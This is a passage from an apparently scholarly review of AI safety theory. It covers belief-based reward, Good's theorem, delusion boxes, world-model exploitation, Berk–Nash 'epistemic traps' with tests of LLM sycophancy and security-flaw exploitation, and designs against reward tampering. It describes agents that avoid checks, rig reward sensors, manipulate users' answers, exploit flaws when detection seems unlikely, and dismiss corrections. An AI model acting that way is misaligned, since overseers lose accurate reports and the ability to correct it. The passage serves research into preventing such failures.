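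If we plot the reward against beliefs from 0 to 1 and stretch a string tightly over the top of the graph, the string's height at the present belief is the highest expected reward the planner can get from any test. With a threshold of 0.9, the string runs straight from 0 at belief 0 to 1 at belief 0.9, so its height at belief 0.6 is two thirds. No test helps if the string touches the graph at the present belief, as it does at every belief when the reward is concave.

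Rewarding the robot only when the task is clearly complete, as Everitt and Hutter suggest, amounts to setting a high threshold, which limits how far a lenient test can mislead the designers. At a threshold of 0.99, the best such test passes with probability 0.606, compared with 0.6 for a perfect test, and only one pass in a hundred is wrong. At a threshold of 0.9, one pass in ten is wrong. A lenient test can keep a small advantage even when the robot can repair its work. At a threshold of 0.9, testing leniently and repairing after a failure is worth 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.9, or about 0.967, compared with 0.96 for a perfect test.

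Once its belief passes the threshold, the robot has a reason to avoid further checks. A threshold of exactly 1 would remove the advantage of lenient tests, but a robot with noisy sensors might never reach it and would then earn nothing whatever it did. Designers could also make the reward depend on the history, so that the robot earns it only after running a test they specify. Everitt and Hutter suggest that the best reward functions may use both the history and the belief state.

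### Good's theorem and what it assumes

The robot that earned its reward from the true state gained 0.06 by testing before it decided whether to make a repair. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent of this kind never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer asked why a person betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on all the relevant evidence to one based only on the jockey's name, when each may be correct given the evidence behind it. Frank Ramsey, in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson, in a 1931 paper, had already found similar arguments to Good's.

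Let E_k be the possible results of a free test, and let V(a | E_k) be the expected utility of act a given the result E_k. The two options are worth

choosing now: max over a of [sum over k of P(E_k) · V(a | E_k)]

looking first: sum over k of P(E_k) · [max over a of V(a | E_k)]

An agent that looks at the evidence before choosing can pick the best act for each result, while an agent that chooses now must pick one act for all results. The agent that looks can still pick the same act every time, so looking first is worth at least as much as choosing now, and it is worth more unless a single act is best whatever the result. In the robot's case, repairing is worth 0.9 whether or not the task is done, and leaving the work alone is worth 1 if the task is done and 0 if it is not. Choosing now has an expected value of 0.9, and looking first has an expected value of 0.96.

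The theorem can also be understood in terms of convexity. Before the test, the robot's best option is worth the larger of 0.9 and p, which is a convex function of p even though the reward for each act is linear. Hibbard's agent, which had to guess a hidden variable, earned the larger of p and 1 − p, which is also convex. In both cases the agent values evidence because it has a choice to make, whereas an agent with a linear reward and nothing left to decide is indifferent to evidence.

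Good's proof assumes that the evidence is free and that the decision to look does not change the facts the agent is asking about. It also assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule and later chooses the act with the highest expected utility under the same utility function. Finally, it assumes that learning the result does not change the value of any act in any state. The agent that avoided asking whether to bake cakes or cause deaths violated the assumption of a constant utility function, because the answer would have changed its goal. Belief-based reward can violate the last assumption even when the goal stays fixed.

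The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, illustrates this with a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She prefers the novel for its suspense. If she first reads a summary that names the villain, the novel is spoiled and she will choose the biography, so she is right to refuse the free information. Schwarz explains that Good's formula accounts for who the villain is but leaves out the effect of her knowing it, which is what makes the novel less enjoyable.

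The robot with a threshold of 0.5 is in the same position. If the task is undone and the robot does nothing, it earns 1 if it has not run the test and 0 if it has. The action and the state of the task are the same in both cases, so the difference in reward comes only from what the robot knows.

Describing the outcomes more carefully may rescue the theorem. A reader commenting on Schwarz's post suggests treating reading a spoiled novel as a different act from reading an unspoiled one. By the same reasoning, the robot's test was never free, since it carried a 40% risk of losing the reward. But the robot still refuses to check its work, however the outcomes are described.

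People sometimes behave like this. In *Information Avoidance*, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) review theory and experiments in which information affects a person's utility directly, as well as helping them achieve other goals. They conclude that this direct effect can give people a reason to avoid information even when it is useful and free, and nobody else will react to what they know. Belief-based reward has the same structure because it makes what the agent knows part of what the agent is trying to bring about.

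Other counterexamples do not involve reward for beliefs. In one of Schwarz's cases, a reliable predictor fills two boxes after predicting whether the chooser will look out of the window before choosing. If the predictor expected her to look, the black box holds $1 and the white box is empty. Otherwise, the white box holds $2 and the black box is empty. A chooser who thinks the two predictions equally likely and doesn't look will take the white box, for an expected $1. If she looks, she will become confident that the predictor expected it and take the black box, which before looking she values at only 50 cents. Looking gives her evidence about the boxes even if she learns nothing useful about the weather. An artificial agent could face such a case if others can read its program to predict what it will do.

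The theorem also assumes exact probabilities. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that it does not hold for agents with imprecise beliefs, such as a probability somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7, under the plausible existing rules for how these agents should choose. An agent like this might turn down free evidence even if its designers scored only the true state.

### Agents that want to predict and agents that want to know

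Two of the agents that Ring and Orseau tested against their delusion box have utilities that depend directly on information, and they respond to the box in opposite ways. The prediction-seeking agent gets utility 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many environments as possible. Its utility after history h is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total prior probability of the environments consistent with h, and this utility counts only at one point in the distant future.

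Suppose each agent can choose where its next observation will come from, and the observation is either 0 or 1:

| Source of the observation | Chance of a correct prediction | Expected share of the remaining probability that survives |
|---|---|---|
| A box that always shows 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A source that shows 1 with probability 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| A source that shows 1 with probability 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

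The 0.82 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, since 90% of the probability remains after a result with probability 0.9 and 10% remains after one with probability 0.1. The prediction-seeking agent maximizes the middle column, so it chooses the box, while the knowledge-seeking agent minimizes the last column and chooses the least predictable source.

Ring and Orseau argue that the first agent discovers the delusion box before it learns its true environment, because discovering the box takes fewer mistakes. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining probability, so an agent makes about −log₂ ρ(q) mistakes before it has learned an environment q with prior probability ρ(q). If the true environment has a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and all the environments with a delusion box together have 2⁻²⁰, the agent needs about twenty mistakes to become convinced that a box exists and about a thousand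 to learn how the world works. Once it discovers the box, it programs the box to show a predictable sequence and never learns how the rest of the world works.

The knowledge-seeking agent cannot learn about the inner environment from a program it wrote itself. However long it watches the box's output, it cannot rule out any environment that contains such a box. Only real observations can do that. Ring and Orseau make this argument for an ideal version of the agent that already knows the true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They claim only that the agent will not use the box *consistently*.

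The prediction-seeking agent avoids evidence by using the delusion box because it can choose what it will have to predict. Its expected score is the probability of the most likely observation, which is a convex function of its beliefs, not a concave one, so it would welcome a free hint about what it will see next. Hibbard's guessing agent earned a reward of the same form but left its delusion switch off, because it had to guess a hidden variable that it could not affect.

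The same difficulty would arise if designers tried to prevent evidence avoidance by rewarding certainty. A robot that earns the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is its probability that the floor is clean, can become certain by looking at the floor or by tipping a bucket of mud over it. Rewarding p squared would avoid this, since the robot would earn nothing for being certain that the floor is dirty.

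Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can rewrite the agent's code, where an agent has to avoid danger to keep scoring. They say the prediction-seeking agent faces a "cruel dilemma", because it needs information to survive but makes prediction errors whenever it takes in information. The knowledge-seeking agent still has no reason to use the box, although the threat makes it more timid. They conclude that this kind of agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard objects that its utility function is very specialised, and that designers need a method that works for the many other goals they may want to give an agent. A knowledge-seeking robot would have no reason to clean the floor unless it learned something by doing so. Since it seeks unpredictable inputs, it might find a detuned radio more rewarding than a clean or dirty floor.

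### How to tell for a given design

The planner's code usually shows whether it scores predicted states or predicted belief states. If it scores states, Good's theorem applies as long as its other conditions hold. If it scores belief states, designers need to know how the reward function behaves across all the beliefs the agent could reach. When the belief state is a list of probabilities, they can check this directly, for example by testing whether the reward for a belief of 0.6 is halfway between the rewards for 0.2 and 1. A reward function that a neural network has learned from people's judgments could easily fail this check, because people tend to call a task finished once their confidence passes some threshold short of certainty.

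The check does not work when the belief state is the internal state of a neural network, because averaging two internal states need not average the beliefs they represent. Designers would then have to study the agent's choices. They could offer it a perfect test once it has no decisions left to make, and deduct a small amount of reward either for taking the test or for refusing it. An agent that scores states, or is linear in its beliefs, will avoid the deduction in both cases. Designers have to repeat the offer at different levels of confidence, because the agent's choice can change. An agent with a threshold of 0.9 would give up as much as 0.6 in reward to take the test when its belief is 0.6, and as much as 0.05 to refuse it when its belief is 0.95. Designers could also offer a choice between a perfect test and a lenient one. This would reveal a preference for flattering evidence in an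 agent that never refuses to be tested.

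## Whether planners exploit errors in their own world models

An agent with no reason to corrupt its world model or avoid evidence may still act badly because the model is wrong. It chooses the plan that scores highest under the model, and a plan can score high because it is good or because the model is wrong about it. Choosing a plan because of such an error is called model exploitation.

Suppose a cleaning robot's model overrates one plan in 200, giving it a score of 1 although it would achieve nothing. The model rates all other plans correctly, and none of them scores above 0.9. A planner that compares ten random plans has about a 5% chance of finding an overrated one, while a planner that compares a thousand has about a 99% chance. Either planner picks an overrated plan whenever it finds one, so a more thorough search does worse with the same model.

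### Where the agent ends

The 2019 argument against belief tampering treats the planner and the world model as one agent. Everitt and Hutter accept that the argument seems to conflict with practice, where planners often choose policies that the model rates highly but that fail in the real environment. They reply that if only the planner counts as the agent, the world model is part of its environment, and the planner may well have bad incentives towards it.

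A planner can exploit errors in its world model without altering the model or even representing it. It only compares predicted scores, so an error that raises a plan's score affects its choice in the same way as a real benefit. The agent as a whole cannot recognise the error either, because it has no other beliefs to check the model against. Scoring plans by the agent's present beliefs removes its reason to acquire false beliefs later, but the agent still acts on any false beliefs it already has.

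On the practical problem of planners exploiting errors in their world models, Everitt and Hutter cite a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber about agents that learn a model of their environment. The phrase "model exploitation" caught on after that paper, according to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), though researchers had used similar language about learned controllers since the 1990s.

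Everitt and Hutter thought this failure might be more benign than the others they studied, because it usually makes the agent ineffective. An agent that has tampered with its reward function often remains capable while it pursues the wrong goal. It might turn ever more of the world into equipment for that goal, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls infrastructure profusion. An agent that acts on false predictions seems less likely to succeed at this. Whether this is right depends on how much damage a model's errors do and how long they last.

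### When a model reverses the ranking of two policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines the problem by comparing two transition models, which give the probability of each next state after each action. Let T be the true one and T′ the agent's. Let J_T(π) be the total discounted reward that policy π would earn on average if the world followed T. The two models are exploitable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

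J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

In other words, π is really better, but the agent's model ranks π′ higher. The definition concerns rankings, so a model can have large errors and still be safe in this sense. In one of the paper's examples, the agent's model mixes the true probabilities with 30% uniform noise but still correctly ranks the policies in a set that differ only in how often they choose one of two actions.

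Two rankings can also differ without reversing any pair, because one may have a tie where the other has a preference. The paper's main theorem applies when the set of policies includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are only slightly different. Two models that rank the policies in such a set differently must reverse at least one pair, unless one of the models gives every policy the same value.

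The proof considers small changes to a policy. At each policy, one direction of change raises the true value fastest, and one raises the value under the agent's model fastest. If these directions differ anywhere in the neighbourhood, some small change raises one value and lowers the other, so the policies before and after that change form a reversed pair. If the directions always coincide, the two models agree throughout the neighbourhood. Each value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so this agreement extends to all policies.

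The theorem also holds for the set of all policies within a fixed distance of the best value, and for the set of all nearly deterministic policies. This matters because a planner would normally ignore poor or very random policies, so reversals among those would have little effect. The theorem does not show that the reversals are large, or that the policy the planner picks belongs to a reversed pair.

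### Why a short list of policies is no guarantee

In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking in the same way, with two reward functions in place of two transition models. They found a similar impossibility result for large policy sets, but they also found that for any finite set of policies, apart from a degenerate case, some imperfect reward function never reverses the ranking of two policies. To find such a function, one gradually changes the true reward function R into its opposite, −R. Every preference must eventually flip, so at some point a pair of policies ties for the first time. The reward function at that point has a new tie but no reversals.

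This method does not work for transition models. They consist of probabilities, which cannot be negative, so a model has no opposite to move towards. Values also do not change linearly with the probabilities.

The paper gives a counterexample with two states, each equally likely at the start. In each state, one action earns 1 and the other earns nothing. With a discount of 0.9, three policies have these total rewards:

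| Policy | Total reward under any transition model |
|---|---|
| Takes the rewarded action in both states | 10 |
| Takes it in the first state only | Between 0.5 and 9.5 |
| Takes it in neither state | 0 |

Every transition model ranks these policies in the same order, so no model can differ from the truth by a harmless tie or by reversing a pair. The example rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that a planner with only a few options must go wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves open which finite sets of policies allow a safe imperfect model.

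### How far ahead a planner can safely look

Small reversals may not matter in practice. The paper therefore calls two models ε-exploitable if they disagree about a pair of policies and each prefers its own choice by more than ε. Whether this can happen depends on the model's worst error, δ, which is the largest gap between the true and predicted probabilities of any set of next states, over all states and actions. It also depends on the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent cares about. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reversal exceeds ε as long as the effective horizon is at most

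H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, this gives H = (2 + 20) / 2 = 11.

The paper also gives a worst case, which we can picture as a machine that earns 1 at every step until it breaks. At each step, the agent must press one of two buttons. One is safe, and the other breaks the machine with probability 0.01. The agent's model swaps the two buttons, so its predicted probabilities are off by at most one percentage point.

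| Effective horizon | Value of the safe button | Value of the button the agent prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 50.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91.0 |

The mistake reduces the reward by exactly 1 at a horizon of 11, which matches the formula, and by over 90% at a horizon of 1,000. Longer safe horizons require much better models. With ε = 1, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ, so raising the safe horizon from 11 to 101 requires reducing the worst error from 1% to 0.01%.

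Most cases are less extreme. In two of the paper's other examples, with an effective horizon of 10, the largest reversals are 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula allows 8.79 and 8.52. Designers would find δ hard to measure because it depends on the worst prediction in any state, including states nobody has visited. The results cover only finite worlds whose state the agent can observe, so they do not directly apply to agents that must infer hidden states.

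### How benign the failure is

The machine example partly supports Everitt and Hutter, because an agent that cares about the distant future and acts on a wrong model may achieve very little. But at a horizon of 11, the agent still earns ten elevenths of the possible reward. A model may also be wrong about only one thing. If the cleaning robot predicts everything accurately except that it expects vases to survive a fall, it will clean the floor efficiently and knock over any vase in its way.

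*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves that whenever a wrong model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward function would reverse it in the true environment. An observer who sees only which of the two the agent chooses therefore can't tell whether the agent has a false belief or a bad goal. This weakens the contrast between an agent that fails and one that succeeds at the wrong goal. However, the proof concerns one pair of policies at a time, so it does not show that an agent with a wrong model would competently pursue some other goal across many situations.

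An ineffective agent can also do harm. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) mentions a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and drove on, dragging the person along. The example is presented as a serious result of model exploitation, but it shows only that acting on a wrong model can be dangerous. The account doesn't suggest that the planner searched many plans and found one that benefited from the error.

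### Repairing a model by asking people

Bhamidipaty and colleagues try to correct the model itself. They observe that a person who could not demonstrate a task may still notice when an object passes through a wall. Their method shows someone two short sequences of states and actions and asks which is more realistic. The model's log-likelihood for a sequence σ is

ℓ(σ) = sum over t of log T′(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t),

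and the method assumes that the person prefers σ₀ to σ₁ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(σ₁) − ℓ(σ₀))).

Training adjusts the world model to make people's answers more probable, which raises the likelihood of sequences they find realistic. The wording of the question matters. In the paper's maze example, a valid route to the goal takes seven steps and a route through a wall takes three. Someone asked which route is *better*, rather than more realistic, might choose the shorter one and so reinforce the error.

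The method needs many answers if it selects questions at random. On several small puzzles, a model trained from scratch needed about a million answers to match or beat one trained on a thousand real transitions. RENEW therefore trains three models together and selects questions mostly about states where their predictions disagree. It retrains them on the answers, measures the disagreement again and selects new questions.

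In the main repair experiment, the researchers gave models of mazes 1,600 answers. These are the percentages of transitions that the models then predicted correctly, averaged over ten runs:

| Maze | Before repair | Random questions | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 answers to random questions made the model slightly worse, while RENEW reduced its error by about a third. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that random questions can overwrite things the model had learned correctly.

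In these experiments, a program that knew the true transitions answered the questions in place of people, and each question compared single steps. Human answers would be noisier, and the researchers expect people to catch only obvious violations of physics. Nobody could notice by eye a one-percentage-point difference in how often two buttons break a machine.

The main results also measure prediction errors and uncertainty, not planning performance with the repaired model. Even the best repaired maze model mispredicts almost 3% of transitions, and a planner can exploit a single nonexistent gap in a wall. When the true next state is certain and the model's most probable prediction is wrong, δ is at least 0.5. With ε = 1, the guaranteed safe horizon is then at most 2.4 steps, however accurate the model is elsewhere.

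### Errors that the agent's own behaviour protects

The cases so far assume that the model's errors stay the same while the planner searches. An agent that keeps learning may correct some of them. If it overrates a plan, it will try the plan, see it fail and may learn from the result. But it won't try a plan that it underrates, so it may never discover that error. Similarly, a man who wrongly believes that his bank would refuse him a cheaper loan doesn't apply and so doesn't learn of his mistake, though he isn't trying to stay ignorant, as someone who leaves a bill unopened is.

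Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, study such cases using the Berk–Nash equilibrium, a concept from the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo. The agent can represent only certain models of the world, each with a parameter θ, and perhaps none of them is correct. If it takes action a with frequency π(a), it comes to believe the θ that minimises

sum over a of π(a) · D(Q(a) ‖ Q_θ(a)).

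Here Q(a) is the true distribution of results after action a, Q_θ(a) is the distribution the model predicts, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly the prediction fits. An action is an equilibrium if it is the best choice under a belief that best fits the data the action produces. Actions the agent never takes have a weight of zero, so false beliefs about them do not worsen a model's measured fit.

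Their main example is a chatbot that can either agree with a user's mistaken claim or correct it. Suppose users approve of agreement 60% of the time and of correction 90% of the time. The chatbot should correct them, but its model assumes that if agreement wins approval with probability θ, correction does so with probability 1 − θ. It cannot represent users who usually approve of both. Its habits then lead to these beliefs:

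| What the chatbot has been doing | Best-fitting θ | Predicted approval for correcting | What it does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agreeing | 0.6 | 0.4 | Agrees |
| Agreeing 95% of the time | 0.575 | 0.425 | Agrees |
| Always correcting | 0.1 | 0.9 | Corrects |

Both habits are equilibria, although correcting is much better. Occasional experiments aren't enough to get the chatbot out of the worse habit, because it would have to correct users more than a fifth of the time before correcting looked better under its best-fitting belief. A model with a separate parameter for each action would learn the truth from far fewer attempts.

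If users approve of agreement and correction each less than half the time, neither habit is stable, because an agent that always does one concludes that it should do the other. Xu and colleagues show that only correction can persist if users approve of it more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time. An agent with an accurate model would correct users whenever they approved of correction more often than agreement.

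An agent can do all this just by fitting a model to its experience and choosing the action that looks best. It doesn't need to represent its own model or want to protect it. By contrast, the change-considering agent that refuses a model upgrade must predict how the new model would alter its later actions.

### Tests on six language models

Xu and colleagues looked for these patterns in six language models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek. In the first experiment, users made false claims, and each model chose whether to agree with them or correct them. Its instructions were to maximise a user satisfaction score, which a program generated using preset probabilities for each response. Each run lasted 50 steps, and the prompt included the model's ten most recent choices and scores.

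The results broadly matched the theory. The models mostly corrected users when only correction had a high approval rate, and mostly agreed when only agreement did. When both rates were high, runs of the same model often ended differently. When both were low, the models switched between responses most often.

These patterns do not show that the models held the false belief the theory describes. A simple rule of repeating a response after a good score and changing it after a bad one would also produce frequent switching when both rates were low. The ten-step memory may also contribute, because after a model has agreed ten times in a row, its memory contains no evidence about correcting.

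In the second experiment, the agent could honestly report a security flaw or exploit it. Reporting earned 10, while exploiting earned 100 if the agent escaped detection and −100 if it was caught. Exploiting therefore has the higher expected reward only if the risk of being caught is below (100 − 10) / 200 = 0.45. An agent that can only believe the risk is below 0.45 will keep exploiting the flaw however often it is caught, while one that can only believe the risk is higher will never try. An agent that can hold beliefs on both sides of 0.45 may stay honest simply because it never tests its estimate of the risk.

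The researchers set these beliefs through the prompt. They told the "overconfident" agent that the risk was below 10% and that it rarely updated this belief, even after failures. This agent exploited the flaw almost every time, even when it was certain to be caught. The "pessimistic" agent, told that the risk was above 90% and that safety was its highest priority, almost never exploited it, even when there was no risk. Xu and colleagues take this as support for their theory, but the models may simply have been following instructions. The experiment does not show that training produces beliefs that resist evidence.

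Xu and colleagues also propose using the effect for safety by designing agents that cannot believe harmful actions are low-risk. Designers would deliberately make such an agent's model inaccurate, and the agent's caution would prevent it from discovering the inaccuracy. The designers would need to know in advance which risks to exaggerate.

### Which remedies reach which errors

An ensemble of models, like the three in RENEW, can reveal errors caused by a lack of data, because the predictions of separately trained models tend to differ where training data is sparse. But it cannot detect errors that all the models share. For example, three copies of the chatbot's one-parameter model, trained on a chatbot that always agrees, would all converge to θ = 0.6.

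Penalties for uncertainty discourage the planner from relying on predictions that may be wrong. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe two methods from 2020 for agents that learn from a fixed set of data. MOPO lowers a plan's predicted reward where the models disagree, and MOReL ends an imagined sequence when uncertainty gets too high. Both make it harder to exploit errors in unfamiliar situations, but may also rule out good plans there. If the agent gathers its own data, such a penalty can stop it from correcting an error. For example, if a robot wrongly believes a corridor is blocked, a penalty for uncertainty about the corridor gives it even less reason to check.

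Some older algorithms, such as R-Max, instead treat unfamiliar states as promising. The robot would then visit the corridor and correct its mistake, but it would also visit dangerous places. If designers can find experts and afford their time, the experts can supply new data more safely by showing what to do in situations where the learned system fails. More data of either kind helps only if the model can represent what the data show. A better model of approval would therefore help the chatbot more than additional conversations would.

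Shortening the planning horizon limits the harm from errors in the world model but does not correct them. Asking people whether imagined sequences are realistic can correct some errors about states the agent never visits, since people can judge a sequence without anyone acting it out. A designer could therefore penalise uncertainty while the agent is acting and also ask people about the uncertain states, so that errors about states the agent avoids can still be corrected. The RENEW experiments compare targeted questions with random ones but do not test this combination.

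## Whether utility learning can be made independent of the agent's actions

People can help correct a world model because the facts it describes, such as whether a wall is solid, do not depend on how people are asked or what they answer. Several proposals try to give a utility learner a similarly independent target, so that the agent can learn what its goal should be but cannot change it.

In the 2021 version of their paper, Everitt and Hutter call such learning processes "uninfluenceable", a term they take from Armstrong and colleagues but define differently. They require only that the expected output of the process be the same whatever the agent does, which Armstrong and colleagues call *unriggable*. The difference matters little, because the two designs that Everitt and Hutter call uninfluenceable also satisfy Armstrong and colleagues' stricter 2020 definition, under which the agent can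 only discover facts that its actions do not alter.

### Treating the right goal as a hidden fact

The first design is direct learning. The agent assumes that the user has a fixed intended reward function, Θ*, which it cannot observe. It picks the plan with the highest expected value of

sum over t of R(S_t; Θ*),

where S_t is the state of the world at time t. Whatever the user says or does counts as data about Θ*, and the agent updates its beliefs about Θ* by Bayes' rule.

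In the diagram of an ordinary reward learner, one path runs

first action → user's data at time 2 → learned reward function → reward at time 2,

and an agent can gain by steering the data along it. Direct learning removes this path, because the reward now depends only on the state and on Θ*. The data can still affect later rewards by informing the agent's second action. That action serves the same goal as the first, so the agent's only reason to influence the data is to make them more informative.

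This is Everitt and Hutter's Claim 4. It depends on three assumptions, which adapt the ones they made for current-reward-function agents:

- The data affect the world only through the agent. If a bank also acts on the father's written instructions, his daughter may want to change what he writes.
- The user's preferences do not affect how the world changes. People do act on their preferences, so this will rarely hold exactly. When it fails, the agent may also want the data to help it predict events.
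- Rewards do not depend on the data. If the father simply enjoys being agreed with, his daughter has a direct reason to ask questions that lead to agreement.

A direct learner is easy to program incorrectly. A designer might have the agent form its best guess of Θ* from the data so far and score every simulated future with that guess. Everitt and Hutter warn that this produces a change-ignoring agent, which plans as if its goal will stay the same. A direct learner must account for what it would learn in each simulated future.

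In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user's tile as soon as possible, learns that diamonds are the goal and collects them. If the grid also has a source that the agent knows to be unreliable, the agent does not revise its beliefs based on information from that source.

In a numerical example from Everitt and Hutter's 2019 version, the user wants diamonds, and an expert has just told the agent so. The agent has two moves left and can use one to ask a fool, who always answers "rocks". Looking for a diamond succeeds one time in four, and collecting a rock always succeeds. An agent whose reward follows the latest answer expects 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 from looking for diamonds twice, and 1 from asking the fool and then collecting a rock. A direct learner that knows the fool's answer is worthless gives the second plan a value of 0.

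### What the agent must know about its sources

The direct learner gets this right because its designers told it about the fool. They must supply a likelihood function, which gives the probability of each answer for each possible Θ*. The agent cannot learn this function from experience, because it never observes Θ* and so cannot check which answers were true.

Suppose the likelihood function assumes that the expert and the fool are each right 80% of the time, and that each answer is independent of the others. The agent starts with even odds on diamonds and rocks. After the expert says "diamonds", the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of diamonds. If the fool then says "rocks" three times, the odds become 16 to 1 in favour of rocks, a probability of about 94%. After the fool has said "rocks" five times, the probability is 99.6%, and no single further answer could change the agent's plan.

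A direct learner normally has an incentive to keep people able to correct it, because their corrections are informative. An agent that has become certain of the wrong goal has lost most of this incentive and may dismiss a real correction as noise. Everitt and Hutter cite Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) for another case in which the inference goes badly wrong. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is a form of direct learning in which the agent infers a person's goal from the person's actions.

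One way to get a likelihood function is to assume that people are approximately rational, so that they choose better actions more often than worse ones. But this assumption describes people who haven't been manipulated. If the daughter frightens her father into signing a form, his signature still counts in her model as evidence that he wanted to sign it.

Whether this gives her a reason to frighten him depends on how she predicts his behaviour. If she predicts it with the same model, she expects no effect from frightening him. But suppose she has learned from experience that a leading question gets the answer "I'd rather stay at home" 90% of the time, and still interprets each answer as right 80% of the time. If she starts out undecided, her expected later probability that he wants to stay at home is

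0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74,

compared with 0.5 now. If staying at home is the easier wish to satisfy, the leading question pays. As with belief-based reward, her beliefs are sure to stay the same on average only if one model both predicts the evidence and interprets it.

### Forbidding actions that would shift expected beliefs

A constraint from Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, uses the gap between prediction and interpretation to detect tampering. Their agent treats the reward signal as evidence about an unknown utility function. It has two sets of beliefs about the reward r in a state s:

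B(r | s): how probable it is that the agent will observe r

C(r | s): how probable it is that the true utility of s is r

The second comes from the agent's probabilities C(u) for the candidate utility functions. Suppose half the probability is on functions that give a chess position 1, and half on functions that give it 0. Then C(1 | s) is 0.5. If the agent has rigged its sensor to report 1, it can predict the report with certainty, so B(1 | s) is 1.

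Everitt and Hutter prove that without a constraint, this agent values every action exactly as a reinforcement-learning agent does, because the utility functions that fit a reward of r give the state an average utility of r. It therefore values rigging the sensor at 1 and leaving it alone at 0.5.

The constraint allows only actions for which B(r | s) = C(r | s) in every state that might result. It follows that

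C(u) = sum over r of B(r | s) · C(u | s, r),

so no permitted action shifts the expected probability of any utility function. This is a version of Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics. The agent can still learn, in the same way that deciding to open the fridge tells you nothing about whether there is milk, but seeing milk does. Under the constraint, the value of an action becomes

sum over s and u of B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s),

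and the observed reward has dropped out. The path from action to sensor to learned utility is still there, but the agent cannot choose the actions that would exploit it.

Designers only have to compare two probabilities, without listing the forbidden actions or finding out whether the agent thinks it has tampered with a sensor. But they must make B and C agree whenever the sensor works properly. The agent that can predict the answer "cake", for example, gives that answer a probability of 1 under B and 0.5 under C, so the constraint would forbid it to ask an honest question. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to specify C(u) robustly enough to avoid such disagreements.

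Some tampering also passes the test. If the agent installs a device that swaps rewards of 0 and 1 in the undecided chess position, both probabilities stay at 0.5. According to the value formula, the agent has no reason to install the device, but the proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward. The earlier chess player that swapped its goal and then lost on purpose gained from the swap because it could act again afterwards.

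### Learning what the user would have said

The second design in the 2021 paper is the counterfactual reward function. Designers choose a harmless default policy, such as going to the user and waiting there. The agent scores its plans with the reward function the user would have given it if it had followed that policy from the start.

Everitt and Hutter draw this as a twin network, a diagram with two copies of most nodes. One copy describes what actually happens and the other what would have happened under the default policy. The copies share the nodes that the agent's behaviour does not affect, such as the user's intentions. Each reward depends on the *actual* state and the *counterfactual* reward function.

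This removes the path from the agent's first action through the actual reward function to the reward. The agent can still use the actual function to choose its second action, because the actual function is evidence about the counterfactual one. According to Claim 5, this evidence is the agent's only reason to influence the actual function, provided the reward function is private, uninformative and state-based.

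In the grid, the agent first has to explore and learn how the user changes the parameters. It can then predict that the default policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds. In the example with the expert and the fool, the agent assigns a value of 0 to the plan of asking the fool, as long as the default policy does not visit the fool.

The method also stops the child from choosing a career by choosing which parent to ask. Suppose the default is to ask the father, who says "doctor". The doctor function then applies whatever the child does, and asking the mother for her more convenient answer only incurs the penalty. If the default were to ask the mother, the banker function would apply, so the designers determine the career when they choose the default.

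An advantage over direct learning is that the agent can learn how people set reward functions by observing the ones they actually give it, so nobody has to specify which answers reveal a person's true wishes. This works only if the same causal mechanisms operate in the actual and counterfactual worlds. The published pseudo-code still uses a hidden intended function to carry evidence from one world to the other, so the designers have to supply a prior for that function.

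The agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the default policy. Suppose the daughter's default is to ask her father one open question and leave his savings where they are. Instead, she invests them in a tobacco company, and he objects. Under the default he would never have thought about tobacco, so his objection does not affect the utility function she uses to judge her plans. A direct learner would have treated the objection as evidence of what he wants.

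### Removing credit for some effects

A third proposal begins by identifying parts of the world that the agent should not use as a means to its goal. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are an example, since designers may be unable to say which beliefs a recommender system should encourage, and may think it wrong to try.

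Let Z be the delicate part of the world and S the rest. A path-specific objective gives an action a the value

expected total reward if S responds to a, but Z develops as it would have under a default action.

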